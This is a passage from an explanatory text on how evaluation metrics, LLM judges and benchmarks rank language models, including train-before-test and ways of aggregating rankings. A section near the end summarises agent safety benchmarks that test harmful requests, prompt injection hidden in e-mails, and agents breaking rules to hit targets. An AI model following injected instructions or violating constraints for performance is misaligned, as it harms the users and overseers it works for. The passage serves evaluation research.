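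Suppose the reference summary has 20 words and a fine-tuned model writes 16, of which 12 match it in order. The model's ROUGE-L score is 24/36, or 0.67. A one-shot model that writes the same 16 words and then continues to 50 without further matches scores 24/70, or 0.34, although its output contains the same summary. Rambling is a fault, but software could fix it by cutting the text after the first sentence, whereas a model that cannot summarise needs more training.

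For this reason, Maynez and colleagues advise against comparing few-shot results on overlap metrics without correcting for length, and they consider human evaluation vital for comparing few-shot with fine-tuned models. Correcting for length alone would not make that comparison fair, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the wording and style of the references, which overlap metrics reward even if readers don't care about them. Even with this handicap, one-shot GPT-3.5 beat two of the six fine-tuned models at writing the first sentence of a news article.

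Length can also distort comparisons among one-shot models. LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned for dialogue, scored 5.6 on describing table cells, while a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters scored 40.2. A gap this large is probably due partly to the form of LaMDA's answers. Similarly, during a training run, a checkpoint that has just learned to stop at the end of its answer could gain many ROUGE points without getting any better at summarising.

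### When metrics agree with each other and not with people

Maynez and colleagues recommend metrics that give consistent system rankings. Agreement between metrics is evidence that a ranking is right only if the metrics make different mistakes, since they are then unlikely to produce the same wrong order.

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether different metrics rank systems alike on nine datasets covering dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each test item, they ranked the systems' outputs by each automatic metric and by each human rating, such as readability or faithfulness to the content. They measured the share of output pairs that two rankings ordered differently, averaged over the items.

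| Rankings compared | Pairs ordered differently | Equivalent tau |
|---|---|---|
| Two human ratings | 16% | 0.68 |
| Two automatic metrics | 20% | 0.60 |
| A human rating and an automatic metric | 35% | 0.30 |

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much a second metric adds. Suppose each metric agrees with people on 65% of pairs. If their errors were independent, two metrics would agree with each other on 0.65² + 0.35² = 55% of pairs, but they actually agree on 80%. On the other 20%, exactly one metric is right, so each is right on half of these, or 10% of all pairs. Both are therefore right on 55% of all pairs and both wrong on 25%. When two metrics agree, they are right 55/80 = 69% of the time, only slightly more often than one metric alone (65%). With independent errors, it would be 78%.

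Combining metrics did not help much either. Colombo and colleagues trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics, and the tau between its predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4.

The study compares rankings item by item, so its results include random errors that would shrink in an average over the test set. Metrics may therefore rank whole systems better than these results suggest. Most of the metrics in the study count overlap or compare embeddings, and it includes neither BLEURT nor COMET. The human ratings may also resemble each other partly because a rater who likes a text tends to score it well on everything. Still, the main finding, that metrics share many of their errors, weakens the case for treating agreement between metrics as evidence that they are correct. This is especially true of ROUGE-L and chrF, which both count overlap with the same reference.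 Agreement with BLEURT is better evidence, but BLEURT uses that reference too, so an odd reference can distort all three scores.

The metric also has to suit the task. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) compared metrics with human ratings of correctness on 11 datasets. The table gives Pearson's r for six of them, with one reference per item.

| Task (dataset) | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
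|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data (WebNLG) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Simplifying text (ASSET) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Translation (WMT 2019) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Summarising (REALSumm) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Summarising (SummEval) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Answering questions (EfficientQA) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

ROUGE-1, which counts single words, does worse than BLEURT on the first three tasks and better on the last three. One exception to the pattern is a multilingual summarisation dataset, on which BERTScore did best. Scialom and Hill suggest that metrics perform poorly when a question has many acceptable answers or when judging an answer takes general knowledge. This does not fit well with the low correlations for translation, where they expect neither difficulty to be large. But a correlation also depends on how much the outputs vary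 in quality and how consistently people rate them, so comparing metrics within a task is safer than comparing tasks.

More references can help a weak metric. On ASSET, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.48 with all the available references. These figures are again for single outputs, so they do not directly show how well each metric ranks systems.

### Translation systems that train on the metric

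Researchers have compared automatic and human rankings of systems for longest in translation. In 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU* showed that a few extreme systems can make any metric look good. A year later, *To Ship or Not to Ship*, by Tom Kocmi and others, used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric orders as people do. This is decision accuracy with the human ranking as the target. Scialom and Hill report that the paper recommended replacing BLEU as the standard for translation with newer metrics such as COMET.

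Newer metrics created another problem, because developers began to build them into their systems. Some systems use re-ranking, which means they generate several translations and keep the one with the highest metric score. Others are trained by reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. Both methods favour outputs with high scores, including scores that are too high, so the metric's errors consistently benefit these systems.

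Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ranked systems automatically by combining two language model judges with three learned metrics (xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi). They warned that this ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair but one. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, then reported human ratings for 16 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top group in 14. Shy-hunyuan-MT did considerably worse than in the automatic ranking, though it was still among the best of the smaller open systems.

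Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of xCOMET and a language model judge as the reward. The organisers suggest that this may explain its drop, and point to similar drops for other systems, some of which also used metrics in training or re-ranking. This is plausible, but measuring the effect of the metrics would require a version of the system trained without them, and the competition did not include one.

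The published scores also show how much overall agreement varied. The table covers three language pairs, each with 18 machine systems, and its agreement figures exclude tied pairs of systems.

| Translation from English into | Human scores, lowest to highest | Pairs ordered alike | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 10.5 to 77.6 | 91% | 4th |
| Chinese | 70.5 to 88.4 | 74% | 2nd |
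| Egyptian Arabic | 0.9 to 77.0 | 40% | Joint 12th |

For Icelandic, the systems differed widely and the rankings agreed well. The Chinese systems were much closer together, and agreement fell, as it did in the experiment by Maynez and colleagues. Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters, whose scores for the same Chinese translations had a correlation of only 0.23.

For Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and people gave them very low scores, so small gaps cannot explain the result. The organisers note that metrics without information about the target language would probably miss this error. GPT-4.1, which people rated the best machine system, had a worse automatic score than nine of the other 17. The automatic ranking agreed with people on fewer than half of the pairs of systems.

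The five metrics also disagreed about single paragraphs. In 56% of cases, the highest and lowest ranks they gave the same translation were at least 40% of the field apart. These metrics were less uniform than the older ones that Colombo and colleagues studied, but all five still ranked systems that had trained on two of the five metrics or their close relatives.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. Developers have moved towards using language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from Cohere, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. It cites 2025 results from Lavie and colleagues, which support this choice for comparing systems but not for scoring single segments.

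*Hy-MT3* (2026) introduces a judge called TransRubric and compares it with the official WMT results for eight language pairs. TransRubric scored 0.920 for agreement with human judgments of systems, and the best competing method scored 0.924. All the evaluators based on language models clearly beat chrF and two versions of COMET.

These figures are for soft pairwise accuracy, which penalizes disagreements about closely matched systems less than ordinary pairwise accuracy does. It compares the probability that one system is better under the metric with the same probability under human ratings. If system A has a 55% chance of being better based on human ratings and a 45% chance based on the metric, the pair scores 0.9, whereas ordinary pairwise accuracy would score it 0. A score of 0.92 therefore does not mean that the metric orders 92% of pairs correctly.

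### Language models as judges of whole systems

For open-ended tasks without good references, a language model judge is often the only practical automatic metric. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 test prompts for each task and score the answers of up to 22 models. In four languages, the resulting rankings agreed with those of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) on 84 to 86% of model pairs.

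The judge accounts for only part of this result. With prompts from Chatbot Arena itself, the same judge reached 90% in English and 92% in Korean, though it did slightly worse in French. Averaging each model's rank across standard benchmarks reached 89% in English without any judge. For translation, the judge reached 79% with its own test texts, while xCOMET and MetricX reached 83% on the texts that people had rated, a difference of six out of 143 pairs of systems.

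Larger judges tended to do better, but not consistently. On the English prompts written by Claude, agreement was 74% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as judge, 70% with the 7-billion version, 81% with the 32-billion version and 78% with the 72-billion version.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons between nine systems, with a plan fixed in advance. On single comparisons, the median agreement with human votes was low, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the ranking of systems was much better, but varied widely:

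| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Flipped pairs, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Two best judges, each | 0.889 | 2 |
| Two middle judges, each | 0.667 | 6 |
| Worst judge | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.778 | 4 |

The cheaper judges, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than the more expensive Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did. The majority vote was worse than the best single judges, which can happen when judges share errors or when some are much weaker than others. A developer could avoid the worst judge by checking each candidate judge against a sample of human votes, but with only nine systems the estimates of tau are imprecise.

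Language model judges are unreliable on some tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings typically had a correlation (rho) of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often changed the order. It also warns that instructions rewarding clarity, brevity and structure favour particular models, such as OpenAI's o3.

Theory helps to explain why an imperfect judge can give a good ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge only marks answers right or wrong, it is enough for it to treat every model in the same way. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right a share *q* of the time then gets a score of

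0.2 + 0.7*q*.

An inaccurate judge can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for each model. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.69, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.725. Both scores are inaccurate, but the ranking is correct because the score rises with accuracy. If the judge accepts 40% of the weaker model's wrong answers, perhaps because they are longer, that model's score rises to 0.75 and it ranks first.

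With three or more score levels, a judge that treats every model alike can still rank them incorrectly. Suppose the correct scores for bad, fair and good answers are 0, 1 and 2, and the judge's only mistake is to give 2 points to 60% of fair answers. A model whose answers are all fair should average 1.0 but gets 1.6. A model with 40% bad and 60% good answers should average 1.2 and gets 1.2, so the judge ranks the worse model first.

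Judges do not always treat models alike. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On a set of hard pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 74 percentage points in how often they chose correctly both before and after padding made the worse answer longer, and by 71 points in how often they chose correctly with the answers in both orders. Testers can average out the effect of order by presenting each pair both ways. The effect of length is more dangerous for a ranking, because some models consistently write longer answers than others. Overall accuracy also hid specific weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on these pairs, at 90%, but when an answer left out an important qualification, as a summary can, it caught the error only 59% of the time, less often than the smaller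 Claude Haiku 4.5.

A judge may also behave differently from one language to another. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same range of scenarios and instructions in each. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues from each model in each language. Chung and Freienthal report that rankings by grammar, readability and fluency held across the three languages, but rankings by coherence did not, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges need separate calibration in each language before anyone relies on their coherence scores.

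The average scores they publish support the finding on surface quality but contradict the one on coherence. The order of the six models by grammar is identical in all three languages. By coherence, it is nearly identical:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
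| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Between any two of the languages, only one of the 15 pairs of systems changes order, and tau is above 0.8. The paper's appendix also describes coherence rankings as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, the two languages with the most negative tau in the main text.

The rankings did change between languages on another measure, which tested whether the judge could tell from a dialogue which scenario and instructions the model had been given. By the published averages, six of the 15 pairs of models switch order between any two of the languages. Errors by the judge may not be the cause, since a model may follow instructions better in Finnish than in Estonian. Telling these explanations apart would require human ratings in each language, but the study has them only for Estonian.

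## Whether different tasks rank models alike

Two tasks can rank the same models differently even when both have plenty of examples and a sound metric. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gives an example from programming. Of ten models, Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in existing software, but eighth on Terminal-Bench, where they complete jobs by typing commands. Gemma 4 26B ranked ninth on SWE-bench Verified and sixth on Terminal-Bench. How a developer should respond to such a difference depends on its cause.

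### Different strengths or unequal preparation

Rankings may differ between tasks because models have different strengths. Kimi K2, for example, may be better at repairing software than at working from a command line. If so, no single order is correct, and a developer should test models on the tasks that matter to users.

The other explanation is unequal preparation. Developers train on different and often secret mixtures of text, so one model may have seen thousands of exercises that resemble a given test while another has seen very few. The first can then score higher even if the two are equally able. If this explanation is right, there may be a single underlying ranking that each test measures imperfectly.

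Giving every model the same practice before each test would help distinguish the two explanations. If rankings disagree because models have different strengths, most of the disagreement should remain after practice, and tests of the same skill should agree better than tests of different skills. If they disagree because models were prepared differently, practice should bring the rankings together. Before practice, two tests of the same skill could then disagree as much as two unrelated ones, because a model's familiarity with a test depends on the test's format and source material as well as its subject.

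A developer who adds a lot of mathematics to the training data prepares the model for mathematics tests and also makes it better at mathematics, and there is no sharp line between the two effects. The practical difference is whether the model keeps its advantage on a new mathematics test in an unfamiliar format.

### The train-before-test experiment

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. The models came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), had 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and included both base models and versions tuned to follow instructions. The team first tested each model as released, with no examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of it on each benchmark's own training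 set and tested that copy on the same questions.

The team trained every model on the same examples, up to 50,000 per benchmark, for five passes. They tried the same three learning rates on each model and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The experiment produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

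After fine-tuning, mean tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which halved the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest gain was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, whose mean tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. As released, Qwen1.5-14B ranked around 50th on NQ-Open, level with a GPT-2 model of 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it ranked around 14th. A model forty times larger probably knows more facts, so the released version probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring did not accept.

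The results by subject also support the preparation explanation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into six categories, such as question answering and medicine. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.61 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.56 between those in different categories, so sharing a subject made little difference. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55, but it rose to 0.84 after fine-tuning.

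The team also compared the benchmarks with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so the team used a related measure, bits per byte:

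bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / length of the text in bytes.

Lower values are better on both measures. The texts were Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and scientific abstracts, all from 2025, which is too recent for any of the models to have trained on them. Fine-tuning raised the mean tau between these rankings and the benchmark rankings from 0.48 to 0.74.

Finally, they asked how much of the difference between models a single number could capture. Put each model's 24 scores on a common scale. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model, and its share of the total variance is the usual measure of how far one factor dominates. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

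(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

The share rose from 70% to 86%, which by this formula means the typical correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this component. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, and that the other apparent dimensions may largely reflect exposure to particular tasks.

After fine-tuning, some pairs of benchmarks still agree more than others, but these differences do not follow the category labels. CommonsenseQA agreed better with MathQA (0.85) than with any of the three other commonsense benchmarks (0.59 to 0.72). Agreement fell for only two pairs, both involving Social-IQA, which covers everyday social situations. The other benchmarks in those pairs were CommonsenseQA and MathQA.

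### What the fine-tuning changed

Sampling error accounts for little of the original disagreement. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80, a rise similar to the one across all 24. When the team treated statistically indistinguishable models as tied, tau-b rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning taught the models skills as well as formats. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original models with five solved examples in the prompt, and tau was 0.61. Five examples can show a model what an answer should look like but can hardly teach it medicine. On this evidence, familiarity with the format explains at least 0.09 of the 0.24 rise in tau. The remaining 0.15 appeared only after training on a whole dataset, and training on 50,000 examples may well remove real differences in ability as well as differences in how prepared the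 models were.

After fine-tuning, mean tau among the eight Pythia models rose from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest gain in any family. Their developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens, so unequal exposure cannot explain the low initial tau. More likely, the smaller models were close to guessing on many benchmarks, which made their order nearly random, and fine-tuning raised the scores enough to separate large models from small ones. The same probably happened with other weak models in the pool.

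The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to the result. The team dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. They also left out seven that require generated answers, because these take a lot of computing power and are too hard for the smallest models. Of the 24 that remained, only NQ-Open and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, require the model to write an answer. The result therefore applies mostly to multiple-choice questions and provides little evidence about the summarising and data-description tasks that Maynez and colleagues studied.

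### Models of the same size

Very unequal models inflate agreement, and this pool runs from GPT-2 to models with 14 billion parameters. The paper's appendix gives mean tau for models of similar size:

| Parameters | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
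| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks put only 64% of model pairs in the same order on average, even after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within a size group, because size is the main signal that separates the models. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that much of the 0.76 comes from comparing large models with small ones, and few developers need a benchmark for that.

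Fine-tuning still raised agreement in every group, so the effect of preparation is not just a product of the wide pool. However, the groups are small, some with only five models, and the table does not show whether the remaining disagreement comes from different strengths or from noise between nearly equal models.

The rows for similar models are a better guide than the overall figure when choosing between competing training runs. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) comes closer still to that situation because it varied the mixture of training data. It found that scores on benchmarks in the same category could change inconsistently when the mixture changed. A developer who picks a data mixture by its result on one reasoning benchmark therefore cannot assume that it would also do best on others.

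### Potential and present behaviour

Train-before-test ranks models by what they can do after fine-tuning, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to fine-tune a base model. Zhang and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct testing. Direct testing suits a company that will use the model as it is, because it measures how the model behaves now, including whether it answers in the required form. For that company, Qwen1.5-14B's 50th place on NQ-Open reflects a real defect.

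Potential seems the right target for monitoring pretraining, because the developer will train the model further anyway. The team suggests using their method to choose checkpoints, but they did not test it on a series of checkpoints from one run. Fine-tuning every checkpoint on every benchmark would also take a lot of compute, and perplexity might be a substitute that takes less. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a tau of 0.78, though the range of model sizes must inflate this figure too. For instruction-tuned models, tau was 0.51.

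The pool included only models with at most 14 billion parameters because computing power was limited. The leading models of 2026 are far larger. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn a format, so they may differ less in preparation, leaving fewer differences for fine-tuning to remove. Only an experiment on larger models could settle this, and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models.

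The method also needs a training set for each benchmark, and many newer benchmarks have none. The choice of training set affects scores too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. If different models benefit most from different datasets, training them all on the same one can itself change the ranking.

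Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model is first trained on that question to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times and earns a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to the same question. The choice of the initial question changed accuracy by less than 1 point. The method also made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar.

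Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared after all the models, including the base model, went through the new procedure. The procedure supplied just one correct answer, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. The earlier fine-tuning may still have taught more than familiarity, since the new procedure gave the base model a similar kind of training.

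One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after equal practice, as the strengths explanation predicts. It had learned from solutions written by a much stronger model.

### One factor or several

Other researchers have found that a single factor accounts for most of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, compared with 40 to 60% in human intelligence tests.

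Krakauer distinguishes the statistical finding that scores rise together from the causal claim that one ability makes them do so. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, whatever the reason, and this alone produces a strong first component, even if no single ability underlies the scores. Krakauer also reports that the component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure comes from four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, even unrelated benchmarks would give a share of about 60%, so the fall is weak evidence that abilities have become less related.

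Sha and Zhao, whose *BenchScope* study showed how the choice of models can reverse a correlation, also measure how many independent signals a set of scores carries. If the principal components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, their effective dimensionality is

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

It equals 1 if a single component accounts for everything and *k* if *k* components contribute equally. The formula gives about 2.0 for the models as released and 1.3 after fine-tuning when applied to the shares Zhang and colleagues published.

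Sha and Zhao obtained an ED of 1.7 for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two of the six, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a rho of 0.96. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, added the most. The variety suggested by task labels was a poor guide to the number of signals. The 14 academic subjects of MMLU-Pro gave an ED of 1.1, while the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, all practical programming, gave 29.

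The figure of 29 greatly overstates the number of distinct skills. Sha and Zhao call ED an upper bound, because scoring each task as pass or fail adds apparent dimensions. Only eight of BigCodeBench's components were stronger than those from randomly shuffled results, and at most two reappeared when they split the models into halves. Three components were enough to reproduce the full ranking with a tau of 0.997. Tasks can therefore differ in many small ways without producing many different rankings.

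The number of signals also depends on the models. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and examined 500 models at a time, ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers trained some of the strongest models for reasoning and others for following instructions. This is plausible, but different training aims would produce both different strengths and unequal preparation.

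### Agreement within a subject

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with other benchmarks as one sign of a good benchmark. Their measure, cross-benchmark ranking consistency, is the mean tau between a benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from the other benchmarks in its domain. They tested 11 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. The values ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for ARC (school science) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), and averaged 0.72. That average is almost as high as after train-before-test, even without fine-tuning the models for the tests. The pool again mixed very small models with large ones.

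The average scores they publish for each domain make it possible to compare the domains with one another:

| Domains compared | Tau | Flipped pairs, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning and knowledge | 0.82 | 5 |
| Mathematics and general reasoning | 0.49 | 14 |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.45 | 15 |

General reasoning and knowledge rank models nearly the same way, but mathematics ranks them differently. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 30 in mathematics and 80 in general reasoning, while the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B averaged 43 and 64. Agreement among the five mathematics benchmarks averaged 0.69, higher than the agreement between the mathematics average and that of either other domain. If noise explained this difference, the domain averages should have agreed more closely than the individual benchmarks, because averaging over five benchmarks reduces noise.

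These results are consistent with some models having a separate strength in mathematics. In the experiment by Wang and Heckel, the DeepSeek models kept their lead in mathematics after equal practice, which makes preparation a less likely explanation for that lead. But this evidence covers only one model family and one subject.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. A test of a neglected ability would get a low consistency score even if it worked as intended. They class a mean tau above 0.7 as high consistency, whereas Sha and Zhao advise adding a benchmark to a collection only if its correlation with each existing one stays below 0.7. The two rules suit different purposes. Two tests of the same ability should agree, and if they don't, at least one has a problem. But a test added to cover a new ability is redundant if it always agrees with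 the existing ones.

### Four safety benchmarks

These studies all rank models by ability. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked twelve models by how safely they behave as agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. They used four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an e-mail.
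- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules or ethical constraints to reach a performance target.

To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, the team used Kendall's W. For *m* rankings of *n* models, add up each model's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Without ties,

W = 12S / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total of ranks. For *m* unrelated rankings, its average is 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance. Recalculating W from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is also below 0.25.

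Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke constraints least often on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded. The team attributes results like this to capable agents following every instruction they find, including the attacker's.

Noise explains only part of the disagreement. InjecAgent barely ranked the models, because ten of the twelve scored zero. On AgentHarm, most models were too close together for 50 requests to separate them. But four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly, with tau-b between 0.76 and 0.92. AgentDojo therefore gives a fairly repeatable order that the other three benchmarks do not share.

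One likely reason that rankings differ between tasks is that the tasks test different risks. Refusing a criminal request, for example, is a different behaviour from ignoring a hidden instruction. But results also differ between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test the same risk. Three models were vulnerable to every attack on AgentDojo but to none on InjecAgent. The study cannot determine whether this difference comes from the difficulty of the attacks, the set-up or earlier training against similar attacks.

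The result is consistent with train-before-test, which concerns what models are able to do. Training every model to behave safely before a safety test would remove the differences the test is meant to measure. But the result means that a single factor in ability scores is no reason to expect safety tests to rank models in the same order.

### What would decide between the explanations

The easiest useful test would be to split each benchmark's questions in half and compare how the two halves rank models of the same size after equal fine-tuning. The models that Zhang and colleagues have already fine-tuned would be enough. If the halves agree closely while different benchmarks agree at only 0.28, the models must differ in ways that particular benchmarks consistently detect. If the halves also agree poorly, the low figure is mostly noise.

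Repeatable differences could still come from uneven preparation that the fine-tuning did not remove. To check this, researchers could write new tests of the same skill in a different format after the models are released. A model should keep its place on a new mathematics test if it has a real strength in mathematics, but not if it had only practised on the old format.

Varying the amount of practice would help show whether it familiarizes models with the format or teaches them the subject. If most of the gain in agreement comes within the first few hundred examples, the models were probably learning the format. If agreement keeps rising up to 50,000 examples, they may be learning the subject, and better agreement would be weaker evidence that they were equally capable before practice.

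The most direct experiment would be to pretrain models of the same size on different data mixtures, some with extra material in a benchmark's format and others with extra material on its subject in other formats. If preparation is the main cause, the extra format material should raise scores on that one benchmark, and fine-tuning all the models equally should then remove the advantage. If strengths are the main cause, the extra subject material should raise scores on every test of the subject, and the advantage should remain after the same fine-tuning.

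## Combining many tasks into one ranking

When models rank differently on different tasks, a developer who can continue only one training run still needs a single order. Suppose model X scores 60, 60 and 40 on three tasks and model Y scores 55, 55 and 60. Y has the higher mean, 56.7 against 53.3, but X wins two of the three tasks. The two methods disagree because the mean reflects the size of each lead, so Y's 20-point lead on the third task outweighs X's two 5-point leads, while a count of wins ignores size.

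### Averaging scores

Most benchmarks with several tasks rank models by their mean score, which assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on any other. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can fail, using an invented example of three systems and six tasks where lower scores are better. The total score ranks the systems A, B, C because that is their order on the third task, where scores run from 10 to 15 while scores on most of the others differ by less than one point. Adding up the systems' ranks on each task gives the reverse order, C, B, A. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) also criticises the mean and proposes replacing it with rules from voting theory.

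The usual remedy is to rescale the scores before averaging. One method divides each task's scores by their standard deviation across models, so that each task has the same influence on the mean. If the standard deviation is 5 points on the first two tasks and 20 points on the third, X leads Y by one standard deviation on each of the first two and trails by one on the third, so X now has the higher mean. But if the scores on a task are close together only because the task barely separates the models, rescaling magnifies noise.

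Rescaling by the spread of scores in the pool also makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Adding a very weak model that fails one task completely will widen the spread on that task and reduce that task's influence on the ranking. A developer can avoid this by using fixed reference points, with the score expected from guessing set to 0 and a perfect score set to 100.

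### Counting wins and ranks

Rules that use only ranks are unaffected by differences in score scale between tasks. The simplest such rule ranks models by the number of tasks on which each comes first, but similar models then split their wins. Suppose X beats Y on four of seven tasks, and a developer adds a variant of X that narrowly beats the original on two of those four. X and its variant then have two wins each and Y has three, so Y comes first. Leaderboards that list several versions of one model are prone to this problem.

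The Borda count uses every position. It adds up each model's ranks across tasks and puts the lowest total first. Some benchmarks, including HELM, use the mean win rate instead, which is the average share of opponents that a model beats on a task. With *n* models and no ties, a model in place *r* beats *n* − *r* others, so

mean win rate = (*n* − mean rank) / (*n* − 1),

and the two rules give the same order.

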